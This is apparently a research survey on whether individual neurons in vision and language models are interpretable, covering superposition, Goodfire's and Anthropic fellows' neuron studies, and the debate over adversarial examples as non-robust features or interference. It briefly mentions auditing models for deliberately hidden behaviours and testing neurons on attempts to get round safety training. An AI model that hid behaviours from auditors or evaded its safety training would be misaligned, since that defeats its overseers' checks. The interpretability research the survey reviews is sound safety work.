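The researchers had previously suspected poor training at the other end of the network. The 2020 catalogue of early vision, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, described the first-layer filters as messy compared with those of other models. It suggested that the training signal had hardly reached them, and noted that InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks much easier to train.

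None of this establishes what the old model's weights do. The improved network is a different network, and a fault that disappears after a redesign could have been superposition, accidental mixing or noise. Even a slight difference in one normalisation step significantly changed the behaviour of a popular copy of InceptionV1, as Gorton found while preparing the sparse autoencoder study of early vision. The retrained original design is closer to the old model, and its deep layers were still messy. Cammarata describes the neurons there as spreading too far, but always into neighbouring territory. That account has to be checked in the old weights, neuron by neuron, as it was for 4e:55.

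### Ten neurons where there had been 480

Superposition and Cammarata's account seem to predict different things about small networks. If networks save space by representing unrelated features in the same neurons, a smaller network should have more polysemantic neurons. Cammarata found that smaller networks instead had broader neurons, such as a single car neuron where a large network has detectors for many specific kinds of car.

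The most extreme test used mixed3b, the layer that holds the curve detectors. InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a layer, so everything the later layers receive passes through mixed3b. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to ten and trained the network from scratch. According to Leiphone, one of these neurons detected curves and rings, replacing the ten original curve detectors, and two others covered the many kinds of circle.

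This result counts against the informal idea that a crowded network will mix any features together, but it is weaker evidence against Elhage and colleagues' 2022 theory. In their toy networks, superposition works only if few features are active at once. When too many are active, the network drops the less important ones. The best-studied curve detector fires at about 11% of positions. If the layer's other features are active about as often, some 50 of 480 are active at any one position, far too many for ten neurons to keep apart. In that case, the theory also predicts that the network loses detail. Cutting the layer to 200 or 300 neurons would be a better test, because superposition would still be possible.

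The versions trained across a 300-fold range of sizes partly fill this gap, since some of them were presumably short of capacity but still able to do the task. Each network's accuracy at classifying photographs matters here too, because a small network that fails to make most distinctions is easy to interpret only because it represents so little.

Leiphone also reports that a sparse autoencoder's features were several times broader than the neurons they came from, and suggests that the autoencoder may have invented them. That goes too far as a general conclusion, because some of Gorton's learned directions in early vision were narrower than the neurons. Whether an autoencoder's features are broader or narrower than neurons seems to depend on the layer and the size of the autoencoder.

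### How a neuron grows

If neurons don't combine unrelated things, something else must explain why so many respond to odd collections of inputs. Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from one pattern to a related one, then from that one to another, as a branch sprouts smaller branches. The idea first appeared in 2021 in a little-noticed subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which Cammarata co-wrote before having watched neurons develop during training.

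One neuron in a language model began as a detector for the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find that it responds to a meaningless pair of letters and to a phrase about home improvement. Knowing that it learned "diy" in between explains the connection.

The arithmetic of training gives a reason to expect this kind of growth. Let $x$ be the neuron's input, $a=\phi(v\cdot x)$ its activation, and $w$ the fixed direction it adds to the network's running total $h$ whenever it fires. One training step with step size $\eta$ changes its input weights by

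$$\Delta v=-\eta\,(\nabla_h L\cdot w)\,\phi'(v\cdot x)\,x$$

The term in brackets is negative when adding more of $w$ would lower the loss $L$. The weights then move towards $x$, so the neuron responds more strongly to inputs for which its existing output is useful. The factor $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. For a ReLU it is zero when the neuron is off, so the neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it at least slightly. The neuron therefore comes to detect inputs that already partly activate it and for which the same output is useful. For example, texts that contain "diy" often also contain "do it yourself", and similar words follow both.

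The same equation also allows the less orderly growth that Lecomte and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which training strengthens unrelated responses that a neuron has by chance at the start. To distinguish the two kinds of growth, a researcher has to save copies of the network during training and check the order in which the responses appear. Cammarata did this with a retrained network of the original design, choosing the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and found that they spread from their existing responses to similar ones.

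But "adjacent" can be interpreted loosely. In another of the essay's examples, which Leiphone retells, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends with green broccoli. Each step is plausible, but with four or five free choices of what counts as related, a person could probably connect rapeseed to almost anything. Researchers could test this by showing people the real sequence of a neuron's responses alongside sequences assembled from different neurons, and asking which one grew naturally. If people can't tell, the story of each neuron's growth adds little to the observation that it responds to several things.

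### Who decides that a neuron is readable

The 99–100% figure depends on someone judging that a neuron makes sense. Cammarata similarly estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations, the depth of the layer, and what counts as a single thing. For example, a Donald Trump neuron also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Both are counted as having one job with offshoots, but a stricter judge could say that each has several jobs.

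From small samples, Cammarata estimates that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97% when only strong activations are counted. There is reason for caution, because many mixed neurons in the 2022 toy networks also seemed to respond to a single feature at their strongest activations.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues see the same danger in several interpretability methods, including the sparse autoencoders that Heap and colleagues tested on random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate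 and testing it against a specific alternative account of what the network computes.

The natural comparisons for the claims about InceptionV1 are a random direction in the same layer and a neuron from the untrained network. Blind ratings like Adam Jermyn's, but of neurons from the original and the improved InceptionV1, would also help. Newer designs haven't clearly done better in existing tests on people. Leiphone names ConvNeXt as a modern architecture whose last layer is more than 99% readable, but the people Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2023 did worse on ConvNeXt's neurons than on InceptionV1's. The layers and the tools differed, so the two findings may be compatible, but nobody has shown that they are.

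### First reactions

*MIT Technology Review* interviewed Cammarata shortly after the essay began to spread. A summary of its report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), gives the views of three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) presented the disagreement more sharply, as a dispute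 over whether most neurons are readable.

Potts's objection was fair to the essay taken alone, which Cammarata describes as a hypothesis with preliminary numbers. Hilton's objection concerns the gap between knowing what every neuron in a network detects and knowing how the network uses those neurons to plan or to answer a question. It isn't clear how anyone would measure 0.01%, but the gap is real, and readable neurons would narrow it only by showing what each neuron detects. Cammarata agreed that some enthusiasts had taken the claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

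### Tests in a large language model

Cammarata had promised technical results on current language models, and colleagues at Goodfire published them on November 10, 2026. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons.

Neurons in such a model differ from those in InceptionV1. A neuron multiplies two quantities, one of which acts as a gate:

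$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, and $g$ and $u$ are its two lists of weights. $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is close to zero when $z$, the gate's total, is well below zero, and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. When the gate is open, $a$ has the same sign as $u\cdot x$. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. A negative activation adds a negative multiple of $w$, so both poles affect the output, unlike in InceptionV1. This is why Cammarata's audit counted poles rather than whole neurons.

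Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could have turned out to be the wrong unit of study. Single neurons might have had no identifiable role, so that only groups or directions made sense. A neuron might have taken extreme values on too wide a range of inputs for any short description to fit. Or descriptions might have been too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

In one test, setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for every token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. So the weak responses, which are hardest to describe, seem to matter little to average predictions.

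In another test, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations by what caused them and how later parts of the model used them. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that had far more effect than the rest. Some had several, and the researchers accept that a few neurons really are polysemantic. Grouping by use avoids one difficulty with the older approach, which relied on a person to judge whether the inputs were related.

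The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. A judge model that read the description could tell text that excites the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though the use of random text makes this test fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best.

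The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is strong evidence that they had found a cause of each neuron's activity. As with synthetic images, though, such extreme examples may reveal little about how the neuron ordinarily behaves. The simulation test covers more ordinary text, so the two tests together are more convincing than either alone.

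### Reading neurons by their output

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap reached similar conclusions outside Goodfire, during a fellowship at Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they addressed three objections to studying neurons: that they fire on unrelated inputs, that a model's representation of a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream.

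One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two questions that look unrelated, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of the neuron, written from the text that activates it, didn't mention John.

In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This matters because a neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its size and sign, so one that responded to both cats and cars with the same sign would have to add something about cats every time it responded to a car. By that standard, the arbitrary mixtures that researchers feared are rare. Still, the count depends on treating "John" as one concept, which is reasonable for predicting the next word but less so for finding everything the model has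 learned about breaking passwords.

To test whether concepts change between layers, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts did turn out to be distributed across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts connected with the fact.

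Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Because an unlabelled neuron needs no extra training, these results make neurons a reasonable place to start, though not yet a replacement for trained classifiers.

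Even if individual neurons are readable, they aren't much help when every answer involves hundreds of thousands of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features as units for tracing how a model produces an output. It finds that neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features, and introduces an automatic method for tracing circuits from neuron to neuron. Sparse autoencoders had seemed worth training largely because circuits made of neurons were thought to be unmanageably large, so this result weakens one of the main practical arguments for them.

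### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

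Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number the model needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The same thing happened in every dense family:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
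|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A fixed percentage is a slightly stricter test for a larger model, whose loss is lower to begin with, but that can't plausibly explain a 20-fold increase. The increase means that a complete account of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear label. Someone who wants to explain a whole model therefore needs a way to summarise hundreds of thousands of active neurons. The increase doesn't show that the neurons are hard to read, because the study did not measure that.

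Part of Goodfire's result may also come from the model's design. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but left alone another expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%, still much lower than in the dense Gemma models.

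The router may make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before any neuron receives them. A neuron that receives only computer code will seem to specialise in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

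Averages over ordinary text also don't show whether an explanation works on unusual inputs, a weakness that testingthewaters (2026) raised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* four days after Goodfire's paper appeared. Explanations have to work on such inputs because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The post proposes testing neurons on nonsense text, attempts to get round a model's safety training, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that an explanation of a model's internals should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's removal of weak activations had little effect on average, but a rare and harmful behaviour would hardly affect an average.

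### Readable neurons and a crowded residual stream

By December 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic, along with Arora and colleagues, had found that language-model neurons are much more useful units of study than the low scores of 2023 suggested. Even the sceptical 23-model study accepts that models can run on a minority of their neurons. Researchers still disagree about how far this extends and what it implies.

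Readable neurons and superposition can both exist in one model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, which needs compression far more than the neurons do because it has to carry information between all the layers. Superposition in both places would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata is largely right about neurons, and Elhage and colleagues are right about the residual stream. InceptionV1 has no residual stream. If the improved version has one, its last layer might be clean partly because features can overlap in the stream instead.

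The distinction also limits what reinterpreting a single neuron can prove. A neuron can respond to several things without any superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also argues. So 4e:55 would have been weak evidence for superposition even if it had detected cats and cars, and reinterpreting it does limited harm to the theory. It has lost its best-known example in a real vision model, but the toy networks still show that superposition can happen.

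The old question of why an InceptionV1 neuron would combine cats with cars seems to have changed, because the combination was probably a misreading. A few days' work on drawn Vs, parallel legs and the weights from mixed4d could make that conclusion firmer. For language models, the share of neurons with one main job is still an estimate by the people who proposed it, and inneratom-ai has announced an independent labelling study to test it.

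## Adversarial examples and the features behind them

A neuron's label describes how it responds to ordinary photographs. An adversarial example is a photograph with a change that most people wouldn't notice but that makes a network misclassify it. The change can only affect the output through the network's activations, so some internal features must carry it. Interpretability researchers want to know which features these are, and whether they are real regularities in photographs or accidents of one network's training.

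A catalogue of readable neurons leaves out part of what the network has learned if the features behind adversarial examples are real regularities that people can't see. If those features are accidents, the catalogue could be complete and still not help researchers predict the failure.

### The first adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples and also questioned whether single neurons are meaningful. They collected the images that most activated each neuron, then did the same for random directions in the layer. Both sets of images looked equally coherent, for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that meaning belongs to a layer's whole space of activations and not to its individual neurons. Four years later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert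 found that neurons make sense more often than random directions.

The most exciting images also reveal little about what a neuron does elsewhere, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, and adversarial examples showed how strange that behaviour can be. For an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the error:

$$\min_r\ \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+r)=l$$

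Here $f$ gives the class that the network assigns. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" found a barely visible change that altered this class for every image tested, in every network. Changing the pixels by about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, could make AlexNet classify all sorts of photographs as an ostrich.

Random noise lowers accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

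A change made to fool one network sometimes also fooled another that had a different design or had learned from different images. The rates varied widely. Between two small digit-recognition networks the rate was only 6.6%, but larger random noise didn't fool the second network at all. Accidents of training should differ between networks, so this transfer was an early sign that the data contributed to the networks' vulnerability.

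### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial changes exploit patterns that really do help to classify photographs. Their features need not be neurons or directions. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

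$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from some permitted set, such as all changes below a certain size:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\ge0$$

A non-robust feature, in the sense that matters here, is useful but fails this stricter test.

A feature can be both very useful and very fragile. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. Every pixel is brighter by 0.03 on average in one class and darker by 0.03 in the other, and each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel identifies the class correctly about 51% of the time. A classifier that uses the sum of all the pixels is right 99.9% of the time, because the class shifts the total by 300 and the random variation has a standard deviation of only 100. But an attacker who moves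 every pixel by 0.06 toward the other class shifts the total by 600, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. On the scale used in the definitions, the feature's usefulness falls from 0.95 to −0.95.

Ordinary training rewards whatever predicts the label, so nothing in it favours ears and tails over a faint pattern like this one.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To show that real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and an ordinary network trained on it. They altered each training image slightly so that this network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it as that class. A person would see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

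In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label. They repeated both on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal reduced-ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

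The fixed rule gives the lowest figures but the strongest evidence, because everything a person can see in the image points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call every dog a cat, and would do worse on normal photographs than the 10% expected from guessing. The trained network scored 43.7%, so the tiny changes to the images must have contained information about real cats.

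In a companion experiment, the researchers used a network that already resisted adversarial changes to construct images that preserved only what its last hidden layer responded to. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way became fairly robust too. When they used an ordinary network to construct the images, the new network classified well but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data, so the architecture and training procedure alone can't fully explain it.

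"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks: two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn the same fragile patterns. The paper tests five architectures trained on the altered images. Those that learned most from the images were also the easiest to fool with changes made for the original network.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as networks use non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to a person, and that the remedy is to change how the model learns. They criticised methods that build human expectations into an explanation, citing the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* as an example. Its regularisers suppress noisy patterns, which makes the pictures cleaner but less faithful if the network relies on some of those patterns.

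### The 2019 discussion in Distill

Distill invited other researchers to test these results and published six comments with replies in August 2019. Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised the exchange. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues reported in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the wrong-label experiment with his own code.

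Goh (2019) asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether the altered images might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. An attack that pushes a dog towards "aeroplane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. The tint is far too weak to turn a dog into an aeroplane. But when the labels are random, nothing else in the picture predicts them, so a new network can learn from a weak tint that consistently matches the label.

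To measure this, Goh took ten features from a linear classifier that provably resists small changes and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal photographs, so visible features probably account for part of the 63.3% in the table. A more flexible model might have found more visible features. With the fixed rule, accuracy was 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh found no sign of leakage. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version with this problem in mind.

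Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, without adversarial changes. If an imperfect network labels green pictures as frogs, a network trained on its labels learns that green suggests a frog, which is often true. On this view, the wrong-label result is one network copying another through its labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the comparison and pointed out that the experiment works between different architectures, so the new network can't be recovering the old one's weights. It must be copying patterns in the images, and those patterns must be useful, or they wouldn't help it classify normal photographs.

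### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

The sharpest challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran looked for changes to images that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten similar networks trained from different random starting points. Such changes should exploit peculiarities of the one network rather than patterns that all of them have learned.

| Kind of change | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on normal images after training on the altered set |
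|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

These changes fooled the original network almost as well as standard ones, but they hardly transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on the changed images learned nothing useful from the changes. It learned to match what the images visibly showed to the wrong labels, as a person would have, and scored 75.9% on test images relabelled by the same fixed rule.

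Nakkiran's figures for the standard changes also complicate the original result a little. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues stressed that networks trained under the fixed rule generalise better from the hidden patterns than from the visible ones. That held in one of Nakkiran's two replications, by 33.2% to 27.3%. The other, which limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change, had the opposite result, with 40.4% for the visible patterns and 23.7% for the hidden ones. The hidden patterns were useful both times, but whether a network generalises better from them seems to depend on the kind of change.

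Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile patterns to learn. Every image was black or white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Fitting the wrong labels required exceptions for individual images, which left the network sensitive everywhere. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

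In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said they had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data alone produces them. They had claimed that some adversarial examples would remain even after the bugs were fixed. They also noted that Nakkiran's changes fit their theory of transfer, since the changes without useful patterns are the ones that don't transfer. Both points seem right. Nakkiran's examples refute the title of the original 2019 paper, read literally, but not its experimental results.

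*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one set of weights.

### What the hidden patterns look like

The experiments show that non-robust features exist without showing what they are. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for them in a case simple enough to inspect, linear features that separate trucks from frogs. For a linear feature with weights $a$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change, robust usefulness splits into two parts:

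$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]-\epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}$$

The subtracted part is the most an attacker can move the feature, relative to how much the feature varies across normal images. Goh found that the finely detailed patterns among the basic ones that make up the photographs were both less robust and less useful, and that none of the basic patterns was clearly both useful and fragile.

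Goh found two ways to construct such features: adding up many weak, fragile patterns, as in the sum over 10,000 pixels, and contaminating a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The contaminated feature meets the formal definition, although its usefulness and its fragility come from different parts. Ilyas and colleagues answered that contamination can't explain the fixed-rule result, because an attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn the wrong label from the useful part. They agreed that the definition needs work, and Goh called finding a better one an open problem.

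Non-robust features may also be more recognisable to people than Ilyas and colleagues supposed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small but informative parts of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averages the perturbations generated from several networks for the same image, which reveals shapes that people can identify, including a frog. Perhaps each perturbation combines a pattern with noise specific to its network, and averaging removes much of the noise.

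*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a higher standard for usefulness. It argues that if patterns are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and it concludes that non-robust features fall short of this standard. A pattern that helps sort photographs into ten classes may be of little use for other tasks.

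If many of the hidden patterns are fragments of visible ones, a network can have readable neurons and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The fragility of the curve detectors had already suggested this. The label "curve detector" accurately describes what such a neuron responds to in photographs, but it doesn't reliably predict what an attacker can make the neuron do.

### Overlapping features as the cause

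A rival account puts the weakness inside the network. Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that interference between features gives an attacker more ways to reach each one. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the total for feature 1 depends on the five inputs with weights of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. With perpendicular features, only the 1 would be there. If an attacker can change the list of inputs by a distance $\epsilon$, the largest possible shift in that total is

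$$\epsilon\sqrt{1+2(0.31)^2+2(0.81)^2}\approx1.58\,\epsilon$$

instead of $\epsilon$. For $n$ features of equal length spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{n/m}$. Each overlap may be harmless on normal inputs, where few features are active, but an attacker can use all of them together.

In the toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues noted that the idea would explain several known facts, such as the lower accuracy of robust networks, which would have to give up some features, but they were "hesitant to speculate" about real networks. When they trained toy networks to resist attacks, superposition fell, but it disappeared only when the attacks were 80% as large as the inputs.

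In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) developed this into a general hypothesis. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present from 100% to 10% of the time. As features became rarer, superposition and vulnerability both increased, apart from a dip where the features paired off in opposite directions.

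Gorton and Lewis then used adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs that an attacker has altered. The resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison the average overlap between features was half as large. These networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. They took this to mean that robustness depends on how the overlaps are arranged as well as how many there are.

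Nobody can set the level of superposition in a real network, so on ImageNet the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They used versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that other groups had trained against attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, reasoning that more superposition makes a layer's activations harder to reconstruct from a few directions. With 8, 16 or 32 directions active at a time, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

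Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for this, but one follows from the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training discourages a network from learning fragile features at all. If the layer represents fewer things, an autoencoder will reconstruct it more easily, however they are arranged. The ResNet18 result fits both accounts, so it can't be used to choose between them.

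They also counted how many of an autoencoder's directions were active on altered photographs. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if interference spreads from layer to layer. A weaker attack raised it only to 128. But the autoencoders were trained on normal photographs and may activate more directions on any sufficiently unusual input. Random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

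### Overlaps between classes

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer, where the features are the classes and nobody has to guess what they are. That layer scores class $c$ as $z_c=w_c\cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations it receives and $w_c$ is the class's own direction. Moving $h$ from class $s$ towards class $t$ along $w_t-w_s$ changes the score of every other class in proportion to

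$$w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$$

which is zero only if $w_c$ overlaps equally with both directions. The overlaps therefore predict the side effects of an attack.

The researchers used an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any change to an input. When the network had one dimension per class, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, adversarial examples appeared, and their direction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction, where 1 is a perfect match.

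The same task shows that interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks, so transfer is weaker evidence for non-robust features. When features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features co-occurred in a strong pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

An experiment on real photographs compressed a vision transformer's activations into a few dimensions before its last layer. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the one for ship, roughly as expected from the overlaps between the classes' features. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so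 something else was mainly responsible for them. The mechanism was clearest with two dimensions, but that network classified only 59% of normal images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimension network.

It may still matter in practice. A common penalty on large weights can make a network use few dimensions even when more are available. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened this penalty, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Many ImageNet classifiers also have fewer dimensions than classes. ResNet18 scores 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. InceptionV1 uses 1,024, which is enough to keep its classes separate, although similar classes will probably overlap anyway.

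### If the neurons are already clean

In 2026, Cammarata concluded that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons. That weakens the case for interference as the general cause of adversarial examples, but they can be explained without it. The classifier that adds up 10,000 pixels has only one feature, so no features can overlap, yet a tiny change defeats it. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

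Owen Lewis co-wrote both the 2025 paper with Gorton and the study in which Tigges and colleagues found language-model neurons to be interpretable. The interference account is also compatible with interpretable neurons if features overlap mainly in the residual stream, as Linsefors suggested for transformers. ResNet18 has a residual stream, and Gorton and Lewis trained their autoencoders on it. InceptionV1, the model where the argument began, has none, so this explanation can't apply to it.

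Overlap can also reflect similarity between classes, rather than a network packing unrelated things together. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, had similar directions, and that the same classes overlapped in separately trained networks. Cammarata describes a similar sharing between related things, as in the neurons for objects facing the camera. An attacker who activates such a neuron still affects every class it supports.

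Weak activations could also matter. Their effect is small on average, but an attacker can push many of them in the same direction. Researchers could test this by removing the weak activations from a network, as Tigges and colleagues did, and checking whether adversarial changes still work.

Another test would be to compare how easily the original InceptionV1 and Cammarata's improved version, whose last layer is readable, can be fooled. If overlapping features are the main cause of vulnerability and readable neurons mean less overlap, the improved network should be noticeably harder to fool. If both are equally easy to fool, the main cause is probably something else.

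### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

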